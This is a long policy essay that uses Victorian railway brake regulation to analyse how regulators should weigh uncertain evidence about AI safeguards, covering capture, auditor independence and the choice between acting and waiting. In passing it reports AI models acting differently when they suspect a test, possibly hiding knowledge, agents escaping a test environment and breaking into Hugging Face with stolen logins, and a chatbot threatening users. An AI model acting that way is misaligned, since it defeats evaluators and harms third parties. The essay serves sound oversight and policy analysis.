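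To address this, developers can build tests from real conversations, measure behaviour in ordinary use after release, and refuse to adopt training methods that make models more likely to suspect they are being tested, as Chen and colleagues did in their experiments with larger models. Inspecting a model's internals may also help. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic suppressed some of the internal signals linked to recognising a test, and according to the model's system card, bad behaviour increased in some cases. A regulator could ask for results with and without such signals, which would at least show how much a good score depends on the model suspecting a test.

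The problem affects some of the four techniques more than others. A model that lacks a fact cannot supply it, even if it guesses that it is being tested, but a model that has the fact could hide it. A separate filter does not depend on how the main model behaves. Test results are least reliable for written rules of conduct, because these are meant to govern what a model does when nobody is checking.

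### How far experts agree

Where trials are weak, a regulator may have to rely on experts. In *TASTE*, published on Anthropic's alignment research blog, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) measured how well AI models can replace experts. They asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. The best model matched the experts' choice 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for a human.

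Random guessing would match about half of the 92 pairs. It would match 60 per cent or more about one time in 25, and the best of several guessing models would do so more often, so the result is weak evidence that even the best model had any useful judgement. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...* (2026) reports that in Sarah Wang's rerun that November, two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it. Chen and colleagues' agents were much better at improving a score than these models were at judging which research was worth doing.

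If the human figure holds more widely, a regulator who asked one qualified person to choose between two proposals would get a different answer from the experts' almost a quarter of the time. A larger panel would reduce individual mistakes but not mistakes that its members share, such as the Royal Commission's error about locked wheels. The choices in *TASTE* are opinions about proposals, so agreement with them does not show that the preferred research would succeed. A regulator could ask panel members to predict the result of a planned trial and publish their predictions beforehand, then give more weight to the members who were right.

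## Who supplies the evidence and what they stand to gain

The people who know most about a disputed safety technique usually work for a company that uses it, sells it or would have to pay for it. A regulator that ignored all of them would have few experts left to ask, so it has to judge how far an expert's interest has affected the evidence.

### Capture by the regulated and by the sellers

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) quotes the economist Ernesto Dal Bó, who defines regulatory capture as the process through which special interests affect state intervention of any kind. Taken literally, this would include a company that sends a regulator accurate test results. It is more useful to define capture narrowly, as the bending of a rule or a regulator towards the interests of the regulated firms or of those who sell the remedy. Capture need not involve corruption, as *A Framework for the Private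 Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) points out. An official may simply hear from one side's experts more often.

Regulated firms gain if they can weaken or delay a rule, while sellers gain if the rule forces firms to buy their product. Both had a lot at stake in the dispute over brakes. By Catskill Archive's count, 3,857 British engines and about 30,000 carriages still had no continuous brake in 1879. At the prices a director gave the Commons that year, railway companies would have paid brake makers between £1.0 million and £1.1 million, excluding fitting, to equip them all with automatic brakes.

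### The engineer who part-owned his company's brake

Francis Webb, the London and North Western's locomotive engineer, partly invented and partly owned the chain brake his company used. In the 1879 debate, his directors disagreed about how much of it he had invented. According to Hansard, Lord Richard Grosvenor said Clark had invented the brake and Webb had only improved it. Hick gave Webb more credit and asked why the company should not use an officer's invention if that officer was one of the cleverest engineers in England. Knowles thought Webb more competent than anyone connected with the Board of Trade.

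Hick had a point, since a company with an inventive engineer should be able to use his work. But the directors presumably also relied on Webb to tell them whether rival brakes were better, and he stood to lose if they were. W. E. Baxter told the House that such interests were common among railway engineers, some of whom had brakes of their own or friends who did. Tennant, himself a director, agreed that there was "a great deal of jealousy and partizanship".

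Webb's interest probably helped keep the chain brake in use, but it does not explain all of the company's resistance to automatic brakes. When the company gave up the chain brake in 1881, it chose a simple vacuum brake, which was not automatic either. Unless Webb had a stake in that brake too, the directors seem to have had their own reasons for distrusting automatic brakes. Accidents and daily use showed that they were wrong, and this evidence would have been just as strong if Webb had had no stake in any brake.

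### The inspector who joined Westinghouse

Captain Henry Tyler had pressed for continuous brakes as an inspector and became chief inspector in 1870. After Tyler retired from the Board, George Westinghouse offered him a place in the company that owned the Westinghouse brakes. Before accepting, Tyler read a paper on continuous brakes to the Society of Arts, said he was considering the offer, and invited discussion.

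The audience was hostile, and one engineer called the paper "an elaborate puff to the Westinghouse brake". A Mr Steele called the brake a rattle-trap and accused Tyler of hoping to make a fortune by floating a company. If he was the Steel whose air brake had done worst at Newark, he also had a commercial interest. Catskill Archive, which favours the Westinghouse, chose these quotations and may have left out better arguments. Those it prints are mostly about Tyler's motives, with little about how the brake worked.

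Steamindex's *Inspecting Officers (Railways)* records that Tyler later became chairman of the British Westinghouse company. He was also deputy chairman of the Great Eastern, one of the railways that chose the Westinghouse brake. He was an MP from 1880 to 1892, including when Parliament passed the Act of 1889.

Tyler was already making the main argument for automatic brakes about three years before he left the Board. He wrote in an accident report of 1874 that a brake should still work in each part of a train that suddenly divided. When George Leeman, chairman of the North Eastern, quoted the report to the Commons in 1879, he specified that Tyler had then been "exclusively" the Board's officer. Major-General Hutchinson, who remained an inspector until he retired in 1895, reached the same conclusion about the Armagh collision.

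The dates do not entirely rule out bias on Tyler's part, because an official can favour a company for years in the hope of a job. He had already mixed public duties with private business in 1857, when, as an inspector, he took out two patents for improvements to railway track, which inspectors had to examine on new lines. But anyone could check his reasoning about divided trains by uncoupling one, so his later career is a poor reason to reject it. His career is a better reason to doubt claims that only he could have verified, such as a private judgement that one maker's workmanship was superior.

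### Railway directors in Parliament

Between 1868 and 1879, from 106 to 132 of about 640 MPs were railway directors. Railway interests had a much larger share of the speakers in the debate of June 1879, when seven of the 12 were directors or spoke for a company, three of them for the London and North Western. The seven took positions that broadly matched the brakes their companies had bought.

| Speaker | His company's brake in 1879 | What he wanted |
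|---|---|---|
| Hick, Knowles and Grosvenor | The chain brake that Webb part-owned | No compulsion |
| Leeman | The Westinghouse automatic brake | Support for the Board's conditions |
| Makins | An automatic brake, ordered but not delivered | No law, but a hint from the Board about which brake to buy |
| Tennant | A brake that he would not say met the conditions | Public trials and pressure, but no compulsion yet |

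The directors may have been defending what they had already paid for, or they may have bought what they believed in, as Leeman's company did after its own trials in 1877. Lord Colville's case is clearer, because when he moved to reject the brakes bill of 1882, his company had already bought many brakes that the bill would have ruled out.

Speakers with a stake in the outcome still made some of the best points in the debate, such as the complaint about fair-weather trials. It was also useful when speakers made admissions against their own interest, as Tennant did about the companies' early dislike of safety appliances.

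The argument that rules would weaken the companies' responsibility deserves more suspicion because the companies used it so widely. Alderman (1971), in *The Railway Companies and the Growth of Trade Unionism*, found that directors opposed both collective bargaining and government interference, arguing that either would divide responsibility for running the railways and so endanger the public. They may have sincerely believed this, but an argument that applies equally to unions, inspectors and brakes provides very little evidence about whether a particular brake works.

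Baxter, by contrast, told the House that he had no connection with any railway or brake company. He also said he had never seen a continuous brake, did not understand the mechanics and relied on the Board of Trade, whose case rested partly on Tyler's work. Even if Parliament had listened only to disinterested members like him, it would still have relied indirectly on interested experts.

### Whether the conditions were written for one maker

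The Board's conditions of 1877 are the best evidence that a seller had captured it, because they suited the Westinghouse brake and excluded the Smith vacuum brake, which was then about twice as common. According to Catskill Archive, at most one other brake met them all, but Makins told the Commons that four or five were claimed to meet them and that some "undoubtedly" did. He was arguing against compulsion, so it would have helped his case to say that only one maker could comply. After 1889 several large companies met much the same conditions with the automatic vacuum brake.

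A rule may exclude a popular product because the product is dangerous, so the exclusion alone does not prove regulatory capture. It helps to check which products each condition excludes and what accident it would prevent. The requirement for automatic action excluded the Smith brake with good reason, because that brake failed when a train divided. The requirement for durable materials is harder to defend, because the Board did not say how long a part had to last. According to Catskill Archive, this requirement also counted against the Smith brake. A rival complaining that the Board favoured Westinghouse would have had a stronger case against this condition.

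### Who produces the evidence about AI

Brake makers could not keep their results to themselves for long, because inspectors investigated accidents and companies had to report failures. AI developers have much more control over the evidence, because they hold the models, run most of the tests, and decide which results to publish. Under the White House accord, they also choose their own outside auditors. AI meets three conditions that *Law Proofing the Future* argues make regulatory capture more likely: the technology changes quickly, a few firms hold most of the resources, and officials know less than the firms they regulate.

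Developers have produced much of the evidence about their own safeguards. Anthropic, for example, tested its own filters, though tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which sells no models, support the same conclusion. Goodfire would gain if regulators came to rely on inspecting models' internals, but a critic used published models to check its work on neurons. Outsiders cannot run such checks on the leading companies' unpublished models.

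Firms that evaluate models or sell safeguards have conflicting interests. A law that requires testing brings them customers, so they have a reason to exaggerate what tests can find. But if a developer chooses and pays them, they also have a reason not to find too many problems in its model. A nonprofit evaluator may care less about fees, but it still needs the developer to give it access. A regulator should therefore be wary both of an evaluator's general claims about what testing can do and of a clean report it gives a client.

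Other groups may also try to shape the rules to serve their own interests. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, which opposes a central AI regulator, lists teachers, doctors, lawyers and media companies among those whose income AI may threaten. They could support a safety rule mainly because it would slow a competitor. This is plausible, but it does not show that such groups have had as much influence as the developers.

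Research on AI lobbying has mostly looked for influence by developers. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts on American AI policy. The experts worried mainly that regulatory capture would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that overemphasized some goals. They said that companies exert influence by setting the agenda (15 interviews), advocating directly (13), influencing academic research (10) and controlling information (9). These are informed opinions from a small group, so they show how companies may influence policy but not how often companies succeed.

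*Anti-Regulatory AI* (Yew and Judge, 2025) argues that companies can use safety work, including evaluations and alignment techniques, to steer officials towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. This would be a third route to capture, in which the regulated firm also supplies the remedy, as the London and North Western did with its chain brake.

Other fields offer better evidence that business comments change rules. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, examined nearly 1,700 public comments on American federal rules. Agencies tended to change their final rules as businesses wanted, but not as other commenters wanted. The businesses may sometimes have had better arguments, so the result does not prove regulatory capture. The same caution applies to California's SB 53, which lost its audit requirement after industry opposition.

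### The dismissals at OpenAI

In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that a swarm of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment. They used stolen login details to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to get information they needed for a task. OpenAI brought in METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's own investigation of the incident.

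OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. The company said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report. OpenAI later described a pattern of misconduct by the three and did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face incident, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026).

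The researchers dispute this. Korbak, who was METR's technical contact at OpenAI, said the company told him in person, but not in writing, that it was firing him because of how he had communicated with METR. He said talking to METR was his job. Wang said OpenAI told her it was firing her for accessing an executive's email. She said the company had given her that access for recruiting, and its IT staff had not removed it when she asked. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they said they feared the company would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

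Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published the violations it found. Both accounts could be partly true. A company may have good reasons to limit what its staff send to an outside organisation, and an employee told to help an investigator may reasonably think he should send more.

Whichever account is correct, OpenAI chose its investigator, and it employed and could dismiss the investigator's main technical contact. Staff in that position at any developer may decide it is safer to tell an auditor less. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a serious danger to the state's Attorney General, federal authorities or people in the company with power to act. It does not list outside evaluators, so it would probably not protect an employee who reported a danger only to one.

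In-house testers can still produce findings their employer doesn't want. In early August OpenAI slowed its next model because its own tests showed that the model's hacking abilities had reached a threshold the company calls critical. But The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* reports that the company had divided the preparedness team's work among other teams in July. OpenAI denied disbanding the team, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked the company to protect whistleblowers and to keep its pause on the model until independent oversight exists.

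### Ways to make interested evidence more reliable

The Newark trials are good evidence for public trials, because the Royal Commission's own engineers supervised the runs. T. E. Harrison, a railway engineer who sat on the Commission, wrote that after seeing the stopping distances, officials admitted "at once" that trains needed much more brake power. But the trials did not test divided trains, which mattered most in the dispute over automatic brakes. A public trial of AI safeguards could have similar gaps if developers chose the tests, so the regulator should choose them after hearing from the developers and their critics.

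Outsiders with access to data can check claims that no trial covers. American government auditors could not settle whether electronic brakes were reliable because they lacked full records from the railroads. AI developers have better reasons for secrecy than the railroads had, since details of a safeguard can help attackers. Approved researchers could be given access on the developer's premises, under a rule that lets the developer remove dangerous details from a report but not stop its publication.

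Paying auditors from a common fund has the best experimental support. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. These auditors often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories then polluted less.

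The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much the common pool achieved by itself. Checking an AI audit is harder than repeating a pollution measurement, and there may not yet be enough qualified AI auditors for random assignment. But a regulator could start by collecting a fee from each large developer and choosing the auditor itself. This would remove the developer's power to hire a more lenient auditor next time.

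The case for limiting moves between regulator and industry is weaker. Tyler's move somewhat harmed his reputation but does not seem to have distorted his advice. Captain Joshua Coddington, an inspector from 1844 to 1847, is a more worrying example. According to Steamindex, railway companies frequently asked him to manage their lines while he was an inspector, and he left to run the Caledonian on very good terms, with ten years guaranteed. There is no sign that he favoured the Caledonian, but an inspector who receives such offers has a reason not to offend the companies he inspects.

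A waiting period of a year or two before regulators could take industry jobs would reduce the temptation to please a future employer. It would also make recruitment harder, which matters more for AI because most of the experts already work for developers. The Board of Trade could hire railway inspectors from outside the industry because the army trained engineers, and nearly all of its inspectors came from the Royal Engineers. Governments would need a similar supply of AI experts before they could strictly limit moves to industry without running short of staff.

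Rules that several rival products can meet are the main protection against capture by a seller. The Act of 1889 is good evidence that such a rule can work, though nobody seems to have compared brake prices before and after it. An AI regulator could publish, with each draft rule, a list of the products that already comply and their owners. If only one product complied, the regulator would have to show that the condition excluding the others prevents a real harm, or rewrite that condition.

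## How much evidence is enough, and what waiting costs

A regulator with honest evidence may still be unsure whether a technique works. If it does work, people suffer avoidable harm while the regulator waits to find out. If it doesn't, requiring it now wastes money and may do harm of its own. The regulator can use a simple rule to weigh the risks of waiting against those of acting now.

### A rule for acting or waiting

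Suppose better evidence will arrive in T years. Let p be the chance that the technique works, L the harm it would avoid each year if it does, C its yearly cost, and K the cost of undoing a wrong choice. Requiring the technique now beats waiting if:

pLT > CT + (1 − p)K

The left side is the harm the regulator can expect to avoid during those T years. To compare it with the costs, the regulator has to put a money value on deaths and injuries. CT is what firms pay over the same period, whether or not the technique works. If firms have to buy lasting equipment, C covers only its upkeep and the interest on its price, because if the technique works they would have to buy the equipment later anyway. They waste the price only if the technique fails, so K includes the price, the cost of removing the equipment and any harm it has done.

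Rearranging the rule gives the lowest chance of success that justifies acting now: p > (CT + K) ÷ (LT + K). Take a technique that would avoid £10 million of harm a year, cost £2 million a year and cost £20 million to undo. If better evidence is a year away, the regulator should be at least 73 per cent confident before requiring it. If the evidence is five years away, 43 per cent is enough, and at ten years 33 per cent. If firms could drop the technique at no cost, 20 per cent would be enough, however soon the evidence was due.

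The waiting time T should run until the regulator can act on the evidence, which may be long after the evidence arrives. The Board of Trade published its conditions for brakes in 1877 but could not order companies to meet them until 1889.

The rule changes if the evidence will not improve without wider use. When firms decline to use a technique, nobody learns how it performs in daily service, and T has no end. The regulator must then choose between requiring the technique to find out whether it works and never having it. Suppose five years of compulsory use would settle the question, and a technique that works would be useful for 30 years. On the figures above, a correct requirement gains £8 million a year, or £240 million in all. A mistaken one costs £10 million over five years and another £20 million to undo. Requiring the technique is worthwhile if the technique has more than an 11 per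 cent chance of working, provided the regulator would withdraw a failed requirement.

Sometimes another country's experience can supply missing evidence. According to Hansard, W. E. Baxter told the Commons in 1879 that three quarters of American passenger vehicles already had continuous brakes, and that Americans believed the brakes paid for themselves in two or three years. Tennant replied that American lines lacked Britain's block signals and so needed brakes more. That difference was a good reason to expect a smaller benefit in Britain, but American experience could still show whether the brakes were reliable in daily use.

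### British brakes in 1879

Catskill Archive lists 3,857 engines and 30,000 carriages without continuous brakes in 1879. At Colonel Makins's prices of £60 an engine and £27 to £30 a carriage, equipping them all would have cost between £1.04 million and £1.13 million, excluding fitting.

Train accidents killed or injured 1,074 people in 1878, fewer than in 1876 (over 1,300) or 1874 (nearly 1,600). Inspectors thought brakes could have prevented or reduced about three quarters of accidents. If the same share applied to casualties, brakes would have spared about 805 people a year, or 8,055 over ten years. The table starts from that estimate and corrects it.

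| Estimate over ten years | Cost | Casualties avoided | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase price only | £1.04–1.13 million | 8,055 | £130–140 |
| With fitting and upkeep | £2.44 million | 8,055 | £300 |
| Only what a law would add to voluntary adoption | £0.79 million | 4,030 | £200 |
| The same, if the inspectors were half right | £0.79 million | 2,010 | £390 |
| The same, using the accident reports of 1870–72 | £0.79 million | 310 | £2,500 |

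The second row uses the higher prices that Arthur Peel quoted in the same debate, £100 for an engine and £35 for a carriage, which seem to include fitting. At these prices, the initial cost is £1.44 million. Makins expected his company's annual upkeep to be about 7 per cent of the initial cost, which would add £1 million over the decade.

Voluntary adoption reduces the benefit of a law, but it reduces the cost by more. At the pace of late 1878, companies would have equipped the remaining carriages in about ten years anyway. A law that took effect at once would have given each carriage its brake five years sooner on average, avoiding half as many casualties as the first two rows suggest. But it would have cost the companies only five years' upkeep and five years' interest on money they were going to spend anyway, or £790,000 at 4 per cent. A more realistic deadline of five years would have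 halved both this cost and this benefit, so the cost per casualty avoided would have been the same. These figures probably understate what a law would have added, because most of the brakes companies were choosing did not meet the Board's conditions.

The inspectors' estimate is the weakest part of the calculation, because they had recommended better brakes for years, they counted accidents rather than casualties, and an accident that brakes would have "mitigated" might still have hurt people. In their reports for 1870 to 1872, they blamed insufficient brakes for only 29 of 502 accidents. That share is a lower limit for the benefit, since better brakes also help in accidents with other causes.

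Whether £200 or even £2,500 was a good price depends on the value of preventing a casualty, and most of the 1,074 were injured, not killed. Compensation gives a rough minimum for that value. The 11 companies that Selwin-Ibbetson compared paid £335,000 in compensation in 1871. Even if they had hurt as many people that year as all the country's trains did in 1874, they would have paid over £200 per person. Compensation can be far below what people would pay to avoid the harm. In 1949, according to Evans, a British coal miner's widow received £984, or about £27,000 at 2009 prices. By 2009, officials valued preventing a death at about 60 times that.

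If we value each casualty at £1,000 and use the inspectors' estimate, L is £805,000 and C is £158,000. If a mistake meant scrapping every brake, K would be £1.44 million, and if better evidence were five years away, Sandon would have needed to be 41 per cent confident in the brakes. But the main dispute was about automatic action, and companies could have removed that feature and kept the brakes. If removing it cost £10 an engine and £5 a carriage, which was Lord Colville's estimate for adding it to vacuum brakes, K falls to about £190,000 and the required confidence to 23 per cent. Valuing each casualty at £500 then raises the required confidence to 44 per cent. If the inspectors were also wrong about half of the casualties, it rises to 82 per cent.

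Sandon accepted the inspectors' judgement, and the trials had shown that the brakes stopped trains, so he should have required the brakes unless he put a very low value on preventing injuries. A minister who relied on the accident reports of 1870 to 1872 could reasonably have refused to require them, though the calculation leaves out the engines and carriages that better brakes would have saved.

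### Why averages mislead for rare disasters

The Board investigated 176 accidents a year in the early 1870s, so one bad crash did not change the average much. By the 1990s serious accidents were so rare that most of the expected harm came from a few that might never happen.

Riddington and colleagues sorted 480 accidents by severity for their study of ATP between Paddington and Didcot, counting a major injury as a tenth of a death and a minor one as a two-hundredth. The total harm was less than a tenth of a death in 400 of the accidents, and equal to 25 to 50 deaths in one. If we take the midpoint of each range, that one accident accounts for 15 per cent of the harm, and the worst 13 account for nearly 60 per cent.

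On their figures, the line would have about ten accidents in 25 years, before allowing for any growth in traffic. The chance that at least one of them would be as bad as those worst 13 is only about one in four. Most 25-year periods would therefore make ATP look like a waste of money, even if it was worth buying.

When Riddington and colleagues simulated the case they thought most likely, the benefits of automatic train protection (ATP) exceeded its costs in 47.9 per cent of runs, although the paper's summary suggests over half. The median result was a loss of £0.63 million, but the average was a gain of £10.83 million because ATP prevented a disaster in a few runs.

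The L in the decision rule should be an average that includes disasters, because a record without any gives too low a figure. If an accident that kills 1,000 people has a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, the expected loss is ten lives a year, but there is an 82 per cent chance that 20 years of records contain no such accident. In 1994 British Rail made the mistake of leaving out accidents worse than any in its recent record.

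Riddington and colleagues suggest judging a project by the share of simulation runs in which its benefits exceed its costs, with cautious organisations accepting a lower share. That share is useful to know, but it is a poor test because it ignores how large the net benefits are. Protection against a very rare catastrophe would cost more than it gained in nearly every run, however many lives it might save in the others.

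The results also depend heavily on the assumptions. When a life was valued at £1 million and the discount rate was 8 per cent a year, ATP paid for itself in only 9.9 per cent of runs and lost £6.36 million on average. With £3.3 million, 2 per cent, and more favourable assumptions about traffic and how long the equipment would last, it paid for itself in 66.8 per cent of runs and gained £42.26 million.

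People also disagree about whether a death in a disaster should count for more than a death on its own. Riddington and colleagues think it should. Evans reports that three British studies of public preferences found no reason to add a premium for large accidents. In one, people valued preventing rail and road deaths about equally, even after Ladbroke Grove. These studies are better evidence than a general impression of public horror, but they concern railway accidents and do not show how people would value preventing a catastrophe that a society might not recover from.

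A regulator can also give too much weight to a recent disaster. Evans describes a common argument in the railway industry that companies should install any device that can remove an existing risk, which ignores cost. In 2008, after a collision at Chatsworth in California killed 25 people, Congress ordered American railroads to install Positive Train Control, their version of ATP. The official analysis put the cost at $13.2 billion over 20 years and the safety benefits at $674 million. That works out at about $165 million for each death avoided, counting injuries as fractions of a death, when officials valued preventing a death at $6 million. Few people doubted that the technique would work, so p was close to 1, but the requirement still failed the test by a wide margin.

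### The argument over evidence in AI policy

The evidence dilemma that Bengio and colleagues describe is the same choice between acting and waiting. The choice is harder in AI because systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks emerges slowly. Developers may have replaced a model by the time a study of it is ready, so waiting T years does not guarantee an answer.

Some critics of early rules want to see harm before regulators act. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell quote and dispute several of them in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, would add new rules only once we understand AI's marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds to that of existing computer systems. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047 partly because they saw "little scientific evidence" that advanced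 models could cause mass casualties. The Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that estimates of the probability of a catastrophe from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to check them against.

Casado is right that marginal risk is what matters. A filter that stops a model from repeating what anyone could find with a search engine prevents no harm, so its L is zero. But waiting until we understand the risk could mean waiting indefinitely. Casado also works for a firm that invests in AI companies.

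Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more difficult problem, because the decision rule is useless without some estimate of L. A regulator can instead ask how large the risk would have to be to justify the requirement. Suppose a filter costs developers $200 million a year, has an even chance of working and, if it works, removes a tenth of the risk of an AI-assisted epidemic that would do $1 trillion of damage. Developers can switch off a filter cheaply, so K is small. The filter is worth requiring if the yearly chance of such an epidemic is above one in 250. Nobody can be sure whether it is, but experts can argue more usefully about that figure than about whether there is "enough" evidence.

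Casper and colleagues argue that demanding strong evidence before acting can prevent anyone from gathering it. Developers disclose selectively. After Bing's chatbot threatened users in 2023, Microsoft never published a report on what had gone wrong. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, and many of them have taken money from the companies that regulation would affect. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown safely nine times before it exploded.

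Casper and colleagues propose treating two kinds of regulation differently. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, and process regulation limits how they do it. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but see it as a reason to adopt process rules at once. They list 15 measures, including registration of large models, outside risk assessments, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

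Under the decision rule, most of these measures have a low C and a low K and shorten T, which is a strong argument for incident reports and outside assessments. The argument is weaker for labelling AI-generated content, which is also on the list, because people still dispute how reliable the required technique is.

A process rule can also be used to delay action, a danger that Casper and colleagues do not address. The brake returns of 1878 were such a rule, and they produced good evidence, but Sandon used them as a reason to wait. A law that requires reports should therefore also set a date by which the regulator must decide what to do about them.

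*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, takes a broad view of evidence that includes simulations, attempts to make models misbehave, and comparisons with other industries. It points out that nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to predict the harm. This is sensible, but such predictions are only as good as the theory behind them, and physicists understand bombs much better than anyone understands AI models.

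Their most useful example, the internet, shows the harm that waiting can do. Its designers built it for a small group of trusted users. In 1988 a student released a program that spread by itself and compromised 5 to 10 per cent of all connected machines within a day. Researchers already knew about such weaknesses, but the weaknesses remained as the network became commercial, because so many people had built on the original design.

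The internet shows that the absence of a rule can become hard to correct. Critics of early regulation often warn of the same problem with bad rules. If waiting does damage that lasts beyond the T years, the regulator should add that damage, D, to the harm the technique might avoid, so the left side of the rule becomes p(LT + D). D could be very large if a developer plans to publish a model for anyone to download, because nobody can recall the copies.

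The two sides of this debate agree more than they seem to. Casper and colleagues criticise a 2024 article led by Bommasani for saying that risks should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal policy". They also object that the article did not list the industry ties of five of its 17 authors. But a high standard is right for rules that would be hard to undo. By 2025 Bommasani and colleagues were recommending disclosure, outside assessments, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, all of which Casper and colleagues also recommend.

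Regulators also get different evidence from different sources. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) found that in public comments on American AI policy, universities, government bodies and civil society groups cited more research and law than others did. Developers hold unpublished results that nobody else can cite, so a regulator that only invites comments may miss the most relevant data.

### Choices between waiting and a permanent rule

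Schuett and colleagues advise starting with broad principles and adding specific rules later, which keeps K low while p is uncertain. But a government can put off the specific rules for years, as ministers did with brakes. It could avoid this by announcing in advance what evidence would lead to a specific rule. For example, a filter could become compulsory a year after two independent teams found that it made a model's safeguards take ten times as long to break.

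Starting with a weak standard can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) uses a mathematical model of two firms. One creates a general-purpose AI system, and the other adapts it for a particular use, such as medical screening. They share the revenue, and each pays for the safety it adds.

Suppose a product earns £4 for each point of safety, its creator and a safety specialist split this equally, and each firm's cost in pounds is the square of the number of points it adds. Without regulation, each firm adds one point, because going further would cost it more than its half of the extra earnings, and the product scores 2. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist to deliver a score of at least 1.8 but places no requirement on the creator. The creator can stop spending on safety, because the specialist will add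 all 1.8 points as long as it still makes a profit. The creator's profit rises from £3 to £3.60, the specialist's falls from £3 to 36p, and the product's safety score falls from 2 to 1.8. Requiring the creator to add at least one point would bring the score back to 2.

This result is theoretical, and it depends on customers paying more for safer products. It is still a good reason not to regulate only the companies that adapt AI models for particular uses.

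Compulsory trials are the best choice when p is uncertain and a trial would give an answer quickly. In the first example, cutting the wait from five years to two raises the confidence needed to act immediately from 43 to 60 per cent, so a regulator who is 50 per cent confident should run the trial first. When Tennant proposed public brake trials, he did not say what result should make the best brakes compulsory. An AI regulator could require each large developer to run a disputed monitor on 1 per cent of its traffic for six months and report what the monitor missed and what it wrongly flagged. To prevent endless trials, the regulator should publish the passing result and the date of its decision before the trial starts.

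With staged fitting, firms begin where the technique would prevent the most harm or cost the least. When the British government refused to require ATP everywhere, ministers told the UK Parliament (1995) that it might still be justified on parts of the network. The safety regulator wanted ATP or a similar system as standard on new high-speed lines, and wanted companies to consider it whenever they replaced signals on a large scale. Installing equipment during construction is usually cheaper than adding it later, and fewer lines are affected if it fails. For the same reasons, a rule on filtering training data should apply to new models and not force developers to retrain old ones.

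Staging works badly when a technique depends on everyone having it. Continuous brakes did, so the Board would have had to stage the work by route or by whole trains. Evans also points out that preventable accidents can still happen on the parts of a network that don't have the technique yet.

A temporary requirement expires unless the regulator renews it, so supporters have to show that the technique is working. This approach suits software such as filters, which developers can remove in a day. It would have been a poor way to require brakes, because the railway companies would have spent £1.4 million on equipment that might be optional three years later. Firms may also do the minimum and wait for the rule to lapse. The regulator can discourage this by making them report results throughout and keeping the rule in force for any firm whose reports are incomplete.

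A permanent rule can also allow temporary exceptions. Trains between Paddington and Heathrow Airport Junction were due to run under the European Train Control System by May 2018, but the system could not be ready in time. After a public consultation and a risk assessment, ORR agreed to an exemption from the 1999 train protection rules, on condition that the companies used an agreed interim arrangement. An exemption like this is safer than a vague rule because the company has to explain what it will do instead.

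The regulator can also let firms use any method that works as well as the one it has in mind, as Alexander Macdonald suggested for brakes in 1879. This lowers K, since a firm that finds a better method can switch without waiting for a new law. But someone has to judge whether two methods are equivalent. Testers can do this for filters by timing how long skilled attackers take to get past them, but a developer could call almost any inspection of a model's internal workings equivalent unless the developer first had to show that its method finds faults planted in models.
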